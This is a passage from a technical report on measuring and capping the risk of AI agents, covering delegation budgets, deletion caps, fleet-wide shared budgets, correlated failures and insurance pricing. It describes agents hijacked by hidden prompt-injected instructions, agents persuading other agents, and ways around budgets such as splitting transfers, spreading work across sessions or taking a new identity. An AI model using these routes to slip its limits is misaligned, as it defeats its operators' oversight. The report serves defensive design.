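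Chen's remedy for split refunds was to add up the payments to each customer over a period. An attacker who controlled ten customer accounts could still send a $50 coupon to each. Because the formula ignores the first $50 for each customer, the gate would set aside nothing for the $500 total. Grouping payments by delivery address or bank account might catch this, but the company would have to anticipate the need for that grouping.

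### Budgets that shrink down a chain

An agent may pass part of its task to a sub-agent, which may delegate again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that a small misunderstanding can spread through a long chain if each agent follows its instructions without questioning them. Delegation would also let an agent multiply its permission budget if every sub-agent received a fresh one.

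Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets six ceilings at the start of each session:

- the number of times agents may delegate;
- the total blast radius;
- the number of irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- the combination of actions from different domains;
- the cost of computing.

Software outside the agents tracks all six. A sub-agent's ceilings can never be higher than its parent's. The sub-agent can use only the resources that both its parent's permissions and its own role allow.

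Each resource has a blast-radius score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the damage would be to reverse, and 20% how sensitive the data is. Muruaga scores a calendar entry at 0.14, a shared team document at 0.40, a customer's personal record at 0.72, an external email at 0.78 and a production database at 0.88. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource's score fits within what remains of the agent's ceiling.

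Suppose the first agent in a chain has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.20 of it. Muruaga's default setting reduces the ceiling by 30% at each step:

| Agent | Ceiling | Used so far | Left | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Calendar, team document, customer record, external email |
| Its sub-agent | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Calendar, team document |
| The sub-agent's own sub-agent | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.29 | Calendar |

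Muruaga proves that the last column can never gain an entry further down the chain. A sub-agent's permitted resources are a subset of its parent's. Its ceiling is no higher and the amount already used is no lower, so its remaining budget is no larger. The parent can therefore reach every resource that the sub-agent can. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the result holds for a chain of any length.

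The proof depends on three conditions. Permissions must narrow at each step, the whole chain must use the same scores, and a sub-agent's record of what has been used must never be lower than its parent's. The last condition is easy to break. If the first agent uses another 0.40 after delegating, it has 0.40 left, but its sub-agent's record still shows 0.50 left. A single ledger for the whole chain would prevent this, as long as the agents cannot alter it.

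Even when the conditions hold, the proof covers only which resources each agent can reach, not the total harm. Five sub-agents, each with 0.50 left on a separate record, could use 2.50 in total. The proof also holds when the scores are poorly chosen. If somebody scored the company's supplier file at 0.05, every agent in the table could change bank details and the theorem would still hold.

Muruaga ran 99 test chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result, which suggests the code follows the rules. The more striking results come from other parts of the system, such as a ban on sending messages outside after reading confidential data. In tests with a simulated compromised model, attempts to steal data succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system and in none with it. But in another set of tests, 60% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because each needed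 only one permitted action.

One attack that Muruaga designed succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another. The budget has the same weakness, since each new session starts with new ceilings. Parkinson and colleagues address this by opening a session only when the owner requests a new task. The company could also keep a monthly total across sessions.

### Two hundred deleted workloads

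An accident with a clean-up agent at Anthropic shows how much the details of a budget matter. Malhotra (2026) described it in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. The agent had prepared a list of computing jobs to delete, but a fault removed the filter meant to select them, so the command matched every job. In 90 seconds, the agent deleted about 200 jobs belonging to roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs whose progress may not have been saved.

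The agent was using its operator's access token and did only what the operator had permission to do, so ordinary permissions offered no protection. Removing its permission to delete would have stopped the agent from doing its job.

A neighbouring team later capped deletions at a fixed number per hour for each type of resource and each namespace, a section of the computing cluster. People can override the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a cap would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. At the rate it was deleting resources during the accident, the agent would have reached a cap of 30 in about 14 seconds, long before anyone could have responded to an alert.

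How the cap groups deletions matters as much as its size. If each of the 20 engineers had a separate namespace with ten jobs, a cap of 30 per namespace would not have prevented any deletions. The team would also have needed a cap on total deletions across all namespaces.

Malhotra calls this cap a budget, but it refills automatically. If nobody had noticed the problem, a total cap of 30 deletions an hour would have let the agent delete all 200 jobs in about six hours. A budget that a person had to renew would have stopped it at 30.

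Neither would have saved the first 30 jobs. A count also treats an idle job and a month-long training run as equal. Counting the work that a deletion would destroy would be better, but the gate would need data on which jobs had saved their progress, and Malhotra was unsure of that even after the accident. Malhotra recommends a second approval from a person for deletions beyond the cap, because nobody can restore a running job once it is deleted.

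Chen's rule of pricing a whole bundle before releasing any of it might have prevented the accident. If the gate had counted the matching jobs itself, it would have detected a request for 200 deletions before the first one went through.

These budgets also depend on knowing which agent is acting. An agent that could choose its own name could use up one allowance, then change its name to get a new one. At Anthropic, separate software attaches an identity to everything the agent does, and any jobs it starts inherit that identity.

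### When the budget runs out

Halting an agent also does harm, for example when suppliers go unpaid. Muruaga measured how often agents completed ordinary tasks while under attack. The full system, which includes more than the budget, lowered the completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person gave those approvals, so it helps to have someone available to approve actions.

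An attacker can also use up the budget on purpose. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as a threat to availability, not safety, and point out that an exhausted budget is a useful warning. The interruption could still be expensive for a company that has to pay its suppliers. Giving the invoice agent separate budgets for payments and for changes of bank details would prevent an attack on one from stopping the other.

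Parkinson and colleagues' own design charges an agent for every minute it holds extra access, which rewards it for giving access back early. In one of their examples, a coding agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions and requests access to one private code repository after another. The charge rises with each request, and the budget runs out after about 18 minutes. By then the agent has access to eight repositories and could have read them all. A separate rule prevents a leak by forbidding the agent to publish anything after it has read private data. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend a ban or individual approval for any action that can't be undone.

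Renewal is a safeguard only if the person responsible examines the request. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, but if a manager renewed budgets as readily, the budgets would only delay the agent briefly. A single request that lists everything the agent has used from its budget and everything it still proposes to do is easier to judge than dozens of separate prompts.

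### Who decides how large it should be

Sahoo leaves the size of the budget to the commander, who knows the mission but also wants it to succeed. Muruaga derives the blast radius ceiling from a company's existing analysis of how much disruption it could tolerate. That is closer to JASON's approach, which starts with an acceptable loss, and to banks, where limits are set by people outside the business that profits from the risk.

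Loss data alone cannot determine how large a budget should be. In Chen's refund simulation, the average loss was lowest, at $13, with the smallest budgets, and rose to $302 when the gate released everything, even though the simulation counts the cost of wrongly refusing customers as well as the cost of wrongly paying them. Judged by losses alone, the best budget would be close to zero, but the simulation leaves out most of the value of the work, which is the reason for having an agent.

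The company can replay a few months of the agent's past requests, as Chen did, to find the smallest budget that would have let ordinary work continue. Separately, its directors can decide how much they are willing to lose.

The two figures may conflict. Suppose the invoice agent needs to change the bank details of two suppliers a month, at a charge of $200,000 each, but the directors will accept a budget of only $250,000. Raising the budget to $400,000 would allow both changes but exceed the directors' limit. A better solution is to reduce the charge. If a clerk phones each supplier within two days of a change, staff could send at most $40,000 to the wrong account before somebody notices, so two changes would use $80,000 of the budget.

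## Exposure across many agents

Suppose the company now runs ten invoice agents, one for each office. They have the same permissions but pay different suppliers. Managers want one figure for the whole fleet. Adding up the ten individual figures is the easiest method, but whether it works depends on the kind of figure.

A fleet's expected loss is always the sum of its agents' expected losses. If each of ten agents has an expected loss of $1,470 a day, the fleet's is $14,700 a day, even if all ten tend to fail on the same day.

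Ceilings add up only if the agents draw on separate money and cannot help one another do harm. Ten agents that can each pay out $200,000 a day have a combined ceiling of $2 million. If all ten pay from one account that holds $400,000, they can lose only $400,000 until someone refills it. The sum is too low if one agent can change bank details that another relies on, because permissions can compound across agents just as they can within a single agent.

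A fleet's high quantiles, such as PFE and VaR, can be lower or higher than the sum of the same quantiles for its individual agents.

### How pooling can raise VaR

If two agents each have a 4% chance of losing $100,000 in a given month and otherwise lose nothing, each agent's 95% VaR is zero, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of them loses money is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR for the pair is $100,000.

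The 95% ES is the average loss in the worst 5% of months. For one agent, those months consist of the 4% with a loss and another 1% without, so the ES is 0.04 × $100,000 / 0.05, or $80,000. For the independent pair, they consist of the 0.16% of months in which both agents fail and another 4.84% of months in which one fails, so the ES is $103,200.

| Monthly figure | One agent | Sum of two | Pair, failing independently | Pair, always failing together |
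|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 95% VaR | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 95% ES | $80,000 | $160,000 | $103,200 | $160,000 |

The pair looks safer by VaR when both agents always fail together. Actuarial Review's *Actuarial Expertise* explains that the VaR of two risks that move perfectly together equals the sum of their separate VaRs. That sum is zero here. A company that judged its fleet by VaR alone might see an advantage in making its agents fail together.

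ES cannot mislead in this way. Take 100 equally likely months. The ES of the pair is the average combined loss in the five months that are worst for the pair. In those five months, neither agent's average loss can be higher than in its own five worst months. Therefore

ES(X + Y) ≤ ES(X) + ES(Y).

The two sides are equal when both agents have their worst months at the same time. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* proves the inequality for losses in general, and warns that when losses come in jumps, it can fail if the analyst averages only the losses beyond VaR. The average has to cover exactly 5% of cases, which is why the calculation for one agent included 1% of months without a loss.

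This property, called subadditivity, is one of the four that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) requires of a "coherent" measure. VaR lacks it, and *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* describes the criticism that this could give a large firm a reason to split in two. Likewise, a company with a VaR limit for each agent could meet it by dividing one agent's work among several. Fifty independent agents like the two above would each have a VaR of zero, while the fleet's VaR would be $400,000.

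*Subadditivity re–examined* finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to use a more complicated measure. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* argues that the textbook examples assume normally distributed losses, for which VaR is always subadditive, and gives a counterexample with two bonds. Losses from agents are probably more like those on the bonds, because most days bring no loss and a few bring a large one.

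### The floor under a shared model

If agents fail independently, a larger fleet has a more predictable average loss, and its ES per agent falls towards the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this stops short when all the agents depend on one model. In the simplest version of their theorem, each agent's loss has two parts:

loss of agent k = M × B + ξₖ.

B is a shock that hits the whole fleet at once, such as a faulty model update. It equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and it costs each agent M. The other part, ξₖ, is the agent's own errors, which average μ. As the fleet grows, the ES per agent at level τ approaches

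M × p / (1 − τ) + μ,

while the expected loss per agent is only M × p + μ.

Suppose a shock has a 3% chance of occurring in a given month and costs $10,000 per agent, and an agent's own errors cost $1,500 a month on average. The worst 5% of months include every month with a shock, so a shock occurs in 60% of them. The ES per agent therefore cannot fall below 0.6 × $10,000 + $1,500, or $7,500, although the expected loss is $1,800. Without the shock, the ES per agent would fall towards $1,500 as the number of agents grew. Nagaraj and Lee simulated these proportions with up to 2,048 agents and found a floor within 0.4% of the formula's value.

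The floor is an amount per agent, so the total grows with the number of agents. A thousand agents would have a combined ES of about $7.5 million a month.

The theorem assumes that the agents' own errors are independent of one another and of the shock, that the shock's probability is no greater than the tail probability (here 5%), and that the agents do not respond to each other. As expected, adding agents does not dilute a shock that hits all of them, but the shock's probability and severity are uncertain. With a probability of 1% instead of 3%, the floor in the example would be $3,500, and with 0.1% it would be $1,700. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a company may have seen one such event in its history, or none. If the probability is very small, ES may also be falsely reassuring, since the shock would still cause $10 million in losses across a thousand agents.

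Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets of the customer-operations agent from their earlier study, in which attacks made every factor worse at once. They calculated how much each agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level.

| Fleet | Needed per agent | Needed for 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone, times 256 | $2,245 | $574,720 |
| 256 agents sharing a model | $782 | $200,192 |
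| 256 independent agents | $153 | $39,168 |

Sharing a model made the requirement about five times as large. Even so, the shared fleet needed only 35% as much per agent as a single agent did, because the agents' failures in the simulation were strongly but not perfectly correlated. Adding up separate figures for the 256 agents would have overstated the requirement almost threefold. Nagaraj and Lee therefore go too far when they say that a fleet on one model earns no credit for diversification. Their later rule, which counts the shared shock in full for every agent and pools only the agents' own errors, is more accurate.

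*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports the insurance broker Aon's view that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of the three largest model providers at 80%.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Using several models is the obvious way to lower the floor. Buying from several vendors may not lower it, because their products may all be built on the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out.

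Even models from different developers can make similar mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If the remaining behaviour has a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average across N models is

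(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average across any number of models could not fall below 0.010. Mixing models could therefore remove only about half of the variance.

More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that diversifying across providers does not address the main cause of similar behaviour. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, since the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. In addition, the study measured trading behaviour, and models may handle invoices differently.

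A second experiment shows how a shared source of information can act as a common shock. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the agents pushed the price towards its true value. The researchers then showed every agent comments falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the pricing error reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. Each market used only one model, so the experiment does not show how much a mixture of models would have reduced the error.

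Common exposure can arise without AI. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how, in August 2007, one or more large investment funds had to sell shares quickly. The falling prices caused losses at other funds that held similar portfolios but had no formal connection to the sellers.

Adding a check that works differently from the agents may help more than adding another model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that build investment portfolios by different methods. If they share a base model, correlated errors could turn the apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends using several models and including fixed calculations that do not depend on a language model. For the invoice agents, such a calculation could check each new account number against the name the bank has on file, which would not be affected by a persuasive letter even if it fooled every model.

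### Failures that spread

Agents can also pass failures to one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent has a connection to c others on average, through a shared password or tool, and passes on a compromise along each connection with probability q. If β = c × q is below 1, an outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak can reach a fraction S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

With β = 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups reduces that to 20%, provided the outbreak starts in only one group. An attacker who gets into all four can still reach 80%.

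A compromised agent may also persuade others to act by sending a plausible request. Suppose the technical connections give a β of 0.8, which looks safe, and persuasion adds 0.4. The total of 1.2 is enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two is valid only if an agent persuaded to take a harmful action then spreads it by both routes. A company that isolates passwords but lets its agents message each other freely has therefore reduced only the risk from technical connections.

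Nagaraj and Lee show that agents could create a common risk even without sharing a model. If agents copy each other more when conditions are bad, their losses rise together although their own errors are independent. It is unknown whether agents do this. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals, but the experiment did not test whether the models copied others more under stress.

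### One budget for fifty buyers

The budgets described earlier cover a single agent or a chain of sub-agents, so fifty agents, each with a sound budget, could still lose more together than their principal can bear. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a budget for the whole fleet.

Their example is a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line and allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses per trading day. An alert about rising prices then gives every agent a good reason to buy at once. Each order is within the agent's limit, but 50 orders of $50,000 come to $2.5 million.

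Under the proposed system, each action uses budget equal to the 95th percentile of its residual loss. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the 95th percentile loss is 52% of the value, so a $15,000 purchase uses $7,800 of the budget.

Software outside the agents keeps a ledger for each agent, for each workflow (a group of agents working on one job) and for the tenant, which is the organisation that owns them all. An action goes through three stages:

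1. **Reserve.** The software checks all three ledgers. If the charge fits in every one, it reserves the amount in all of them in a single step. If it would exceed any of the budgets, the software refuses the action or refers it to someone with authority.
2. **Confirm.** When the action goes ahead, the reservation becomes a committed charge.
3. **Cancel.** If the agent abandons the action, or the company successfully reverses it, the software returns the amount to the ledgers.

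Suppose an agent has used $10,000 of its $40,000 budget, its workflow has used $115,000 of $120,000, and the tenant has used $180,000 of $250,000. The software refuses a $7,800 charge because it would bring the workflow to $122,800, even though the agent and the tenant both have enough left in their budgets.

As in Chen's system, the software classifies each action itself, so a compromised agent cannot label a final payment as refundable. When the type is unclear, the software charges the highest rate that might apply. If someone approves an exception, the amount goes into a separate, audited allowance, and the ordinary budget stays the same. The budget refills at the end of each period.

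### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this company 300 times. The agents in the simulation are random processes, not language models. Each run has 1,000 time steps, with a price alert that lasts for 50 of them and makes each agent 100 times as likely to buy. On average, the agents make about 24 routine purchases per run and 125 during the alert.

With only the separate checks on each agent, every purchase went through and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. The average loss was $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance.

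| Number of agents | Average loss with separate checks | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The increase from 2.4 to 48 comes from keeping the tolerance at $250,000 while 20 times as many agents make 20 times as many purchases. The 0.48 stays steady because the charges add up to $250,000 when the budget is full, and the average loss is 25/52 of the charge.

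A shared budget lets the agents that need to buy use the part of the tolerance that others don't use. If the company instead divided the tolerance equally in advance, each of the 50 agents would have $5,000, too little for a typical $15,000 purchase.

The shared budget also limits transfers that are split into smaller orders. When attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the limit, the separate checks let all of it through. The shared budget stopped the transfer at $459,000, however finely the attackers divided it.

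Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared the budget with a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. With no delay in observing losses, the total reached 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 steps, as long as the alert itself, it reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no shared control. A company that could observe losses instantly might reasonably prefer the circuit breaker, since the overshoot is small and the agents can use the full tolerance, but companies usually take days or weeks to learn how much of a bad purchase they can recover.

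The budget can also block useful work. It let through all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those the alert prompted, some of which may have been good decisions. After these purchases used up the budget, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Allowing a person to approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the later purchases but added $75,000 in approved exposure. When one workflow went rogue, capping each workflow at 60% of the total raised the share of the other workflows' purchases that went through from 48% to 89%.

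### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget, but actual losses stay within it only if the charges are accurate. In the main simulation they were accurate by construction, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested what happens when something is wrong.

| Problem | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges set at half their true level | 32% |
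| Budget set at twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Attackers' final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Average recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the alert | 59% |
| The same fall, with charges corrected after 5 steps | 39% |

Charges that are too low go unnoticed because the ledger still shows room. If charges were four times the true level, though, the agents could complete only 5% of the value they proposed, and someone would probably complain. A company that is unsure of a charge should therefore start high.

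The fall in recovery is a form of wrong-way risk, because the same event increases both the number of purchases and the loss on each one. The average loss rises to 75% of a purchase's value, but the charge stays at 52%. If every purchase in a full ledger were affected, losses would average 1.44 times the tolerance.

Correcting the charges helps only if it happens almost at once. During the alert, the 50 agents propose about 25 purchases in ten steps, with charges totaling roughly $200,000. That would use up most of the budget even if none of it had been used beforehand, and correcting the charges after ten steps worked no better than leaving them uncorrected. The company would do better to set higher charges in advance for purchases that respond to the same alert. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider working out those charges the main unsolved problem.

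As with PFE, the 95th percentile is zero when losses are rare enough, so a budget based on it would charge nothing for the invoice agent's payments and allow any number of them. Charging the 95% ES would avoid this. With a hazard of 0.001 and an average loss of $2,000 on a harmful payment, the charge would be 0.001 × $2,000 / 0.05, or $40. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose VaR because it is familiar to companies and easy to simulate, and say their design would also work with other measures.

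### Whether agents act alike

A shared budget matters most if many agents tend to do the same thing at the same time. In the simulation they do so because the researchers programmed the alert to cause it. To find out whether real models behave similarly, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 records of agents working on two public benchmarks. They looked for tool calls with external effects, such as paying, refunding, deleting or sending, and found that these made up 22% of all the agents' tool calls.

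The first benchmark tests customer service agents for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler treated repeated attempts at each of its 165 tasks as a fleet of agents facing the same situation. They compared the agreement within each fleet with that expected by chance if the task made no difference. It was far stronger, so which external effect occurred depended on the task rather than on the individual agent.

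Much of that agreement comes from the design of the benchmark. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each *τ-bench* task so that the customer's wishes and the company's rules allow only one correct outcome. They reran each shop task more than 40 times to find and remove ambiguities. Agents that complete a task correctly therefore have to make the same changes. Their agreement would be more surprising if the tasks allowed several reasonable choices.

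The second benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler grouped runs in which agents had different tasks but read the same hidden instruction. Across 35 such instructions, the same external effect occurred in 84% of runs on average, and in at least 48% for each instruction.

This is better evidence of a common shock, because the agents' own tasks gave them no reason to act alike. But the categories are broad, and some agents might have sent a message or created a file anyway. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do not report how often the same effects occurred without the hidden instruction, so the 84% does not measure how often the attack succeeded.

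They conclude that correlated effects are the common case in practice, but benchmark records can't establish this. The records involve no real customers or money, and they show which actions agents took but not what those actions cost. The records also don't show how often agents in a working company face the same trigger. Fifty purchasing agents that handle different product lines might rarely do so.

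The company can test its own fleet more directly by giving copies of all ten invoice agents the same forged letter about a supplier's new bank account and counting how many change the supplier's bank details. If eight do, the company should add up those eight exposures in full when it plans for that attack, even if the agents run on different models.

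## Whether one number can stand for an agent's authority

The directors of a company with ten invoice agents, a trading agent and a customer service agent would like one figure for each agent's authority, so that they could rank the agents and cap the total. Supervisors have such a figure for banks. They can state in dollars how much capital a bank needs, however many loans and swaps it holds. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. In their view, capital works only because a bank's losses share a unit, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of any loss, and later income can replace the money lost.

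### Harms without a common unit

A bank can add a loss on a mortgage to a loss on a swap because both are in dollars. An agent might leak customers' records, pay the wrong account and break a rule on approvals in one session. Nagaraj and Lee hold that there is no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and that choosing one only hides a value judgement inside a constant. They therefore keep a separate amount for each kind of harm.

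But people do set such rates. Courts award money for injuries, deaths and invasions of privacy, and insurers cover doctors and lawyers against professional errors. The earlier list of harms for the invoice agent put $250,000 on a leak of 10,000 records, or $25 a record. A price like that can be a reasonable estimate of what the company would pay in claims and fines, though it may leave out much of the harm to the people whose records were leaked.

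A company that refuses to put a price on each kind of harm still judges which matters more. If it spends $50,000 on preventing mistaken payments and nothing on preventing leaks, it has already decided that mistaken payments matter more.

### Safeguards that cannot replace one another

If ρ(X) is the capital a bank needs for its position X, and the bank adds m dollars of cash, then

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.

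If a bank needs another $10 million and receives $1 million in cash, it still needs $9 million, whether its losses would come from mortgages or swaps.

An agent's safeguards include human review, rollback, narrower permissions and off switches. A company cannot use spare reviewers to restore a deleted invoice, or spare backup space to check a payment. The amount of harm removed by each extra unit of a safeguard also varies. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-operations agent, adding review capacity lowered the 99% VaR of financial losses by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 per unit by the end.

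### Money and harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee consider reversibility the one condition with no workaround. A company cannot take back leaked data or an irrevocable payment, so they conclude that a reserve against such harm serves no purpose.

This confuses reversing a loss with surviving it. A bank's capital keeps it solvent after a bad loan, but doesn't recover the money. A company with $80,000 in reserve can likewise survive an irrevocable payment of $80,000, yet payments of about that size are the "catastrophe" in Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation.

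The argument against using a single dollar figure is much stronger for harm that money cannot replace, such as a patient's death, and for harm to people whom the reserve will never compensate. A dollar figure can therefore cover most of what matters about an agent that only makes payments, but not about one that handles medical records.

### A set of acceptable safeguards

Instead of an amount of capital, Nagaraj and Lee propose a measure whose value is a set: all the combinations of safeguards that would make the agent acceptable. If m is a combination and X(m) is the harm that remains under it,

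ρ(X) = {m : X(m) is acceptable}.

The company defines "acceptable" with a limit on tail losses for each kind of harm and a cap on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. In the simulation, the limits for one episode were $2,500 of financial loss, 6 points on an index of data exposure and 6 on an index of rule-breaking. The cap on catastrophes was one in 1,000 episodes.

The simulation tested combinations of review and rollback, each on a scale from 0 to 3, and 53% were acceptable. Below about one unit of review, no amount of rollback was enough, because rollback could not undo the catastrophic payments. An ordinary risk score could show that a combination with too little review fails, but the set of acceptable combinations also shows that more rollback would not fix it.

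The result depends heavily on how the company writes its limits. The 53% applies when the financial limit is on VaR. It falls to zero if the limit is on expected shortfall, which review and rollback never brought below $2,500. The cap on catastrophes is also looser than it looks, since a company with a million episodes a year would accept up to 1,000 catastrophes.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest that the finance department set the limit on money, the security chief the limit on data, and the compliance officer the limit on rule-breaking. Only the board or a risk committee could trade one limit off against another.

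The analysis returns to a single number at the end, after adding a third safeguard and assigning a cost to each one. The third safeguard, prevention, makes a share of the irreversible actions unavailable to the agent. The cheapest acceptable combination of safeguards costs 8.88 units, and a company could rank its agents by that cost.

The calculation also produces exchange rates between harms. Loosening the data limit slightly saves 0.48 cost units per index point, and loosening the rule-breaking limit saves 0.30. The value judgement now lies in setting the limits rather than the prices, and directors may find limits easier to debate.

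### The irreversibility theorem

Nagaraj and Lee's proof about irreversible losses, mentioned earlier, puts a figure on the problem. Without prevention, the expected shortfall at level τ cannot fall below

θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ)).

Here θ is the smallest loss from an irreversible action, and p is the probability of such an action in one episode under the worst attack the company plans for. If this floor is above the company's limit, the company needs to prevent such actions.

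In their example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.594% and the level is 99%, so the floor is about $29,700, far above the limit of $2,500. The simulated minimum was even higher, about $148,000, because most irreversible payments were well over $50,000.

A company can calculate the floor before it builds anything. On the earlier figures, the invoice agent has a 0.01% chance per day of a leak that costs $250,000. The floor is $2,500 a day at the 99% level and $25,000 at the 99.9% level. A company with a daily limit of $5,000 would need prevention at the 99.9% level but not necessarily at the 99% level.

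The proof assumes that reviewers cannot block irreversible actions. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if reviewers can block them with probability q, the floor is multiplied by 1 − q. Reviewers who blocked 90% of these actions would lower the floor from $148,000 to about $14,800, still almost six times the $2,500 limit. To meet the limit, they would have to block about 98.3%, even if the agent caused no other losses.

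In the cheapest acceptable combination, prevention removes about 99% of the irreversible harm. Reviewers who blocked the same share of that harm would lower the expected shortfall just as much. The example is therefore good evidence that a safeguard against irreversible harm must be nearly perfect, but it does not show that only prevention can be that effective.

### Monitoring an agent while it runs

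For reversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee find that monitoring can work if detection and reaction finish before the harm reaches the limit. In one example, a faulty trading agent would exceed its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks the agent every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem. By the same formula, one that checks every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

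They reach the opposite conclusion for irreversible harm. If catastrophes occur at a rate Λ, the probability of at least one over a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT),

and this is the same for every monitoring system. With a rate of 0.01% per working day, the invoice agent would have a 2.5% chance of a leak in a year of 250 days, however many monitors the company installed.

This result assumes that an irreversible action takes no time and that nothing the monitors do can change Λ. The second assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. A simulation also found that extra monitors made no difference, but this was almost guaranteed because it drew the time of each catastrophe independently of the monitors.

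Monitoring can help even when the action is instantaneous, because the problem often starts before the action. Suppose an attacker who controls the invoice agent has a 50% chance of leaking the records within eight hours, and the risk is constant over that time. If staff notice the attack and shut the agent down after one hour, the chance falls to about 8%.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that a settlement delay or a confirmation step gives people time to intervene, but they classify both as prevention. This definition makes their claim about monitoring much less surprising. The practical advice that a company should build a pause into its payment system before it buys a faster alarm is still sound.

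### What an insurer's price measures

A common unit has an obvious attraction, because it lets a company compare an agent's risk with its benefits and with other agents. Xu and colleagues, whose irreversibility scale came up earlier, use their action scores to price insurance for each episode. The expected claim is

p × v × (1 − r) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)],

where p is the probability of a loss, S its size, D the deductible, C the most the policy covers and r the share the customer keeps. The factor v reflects how clearly the logs show that the agent caused the loss. The premium adds a margin and a charge based on the average claim in the worst 5% of episodes.

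In 25,000 simulated episodes, charging every customer of a product the same price produced an average error of $17,700. Basing the price on the customer, the task and the agent's log reduced the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for everyone else.

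The test favoured the detailed price, because the losses came from Xu and colleagues' own rules for converting logs into dollars. They present the results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as final insurance rates.

More accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses. In 1,000 real coding sessions with estimated losses, the expected shortfall fell only when the system also used the logs to decide when to step in before damage occurred. It then fell by 72%, to $3,100. The system reviewed 18.8% of the sessions, while a panel of AI reviewers reviewed 51.3% to achieve the same reduction.

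Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, because an insurer has no comparable history for an agent that might do anything.

An insurer's price also reflects the terms of the policy. Suppose the invoice agent's policy has a $10,000 deductible, covers at most $100,000 and leaves the company 10% of the covered amount. If a thief takes $350,000 and the logs are clear, the insurer pays $90,000. It would pay the same on a theft of $1.05 million. Two agents with these exposures could therefore have the same premium, although one exposes its principal to a theft three times as large.

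### Collateral for a single job

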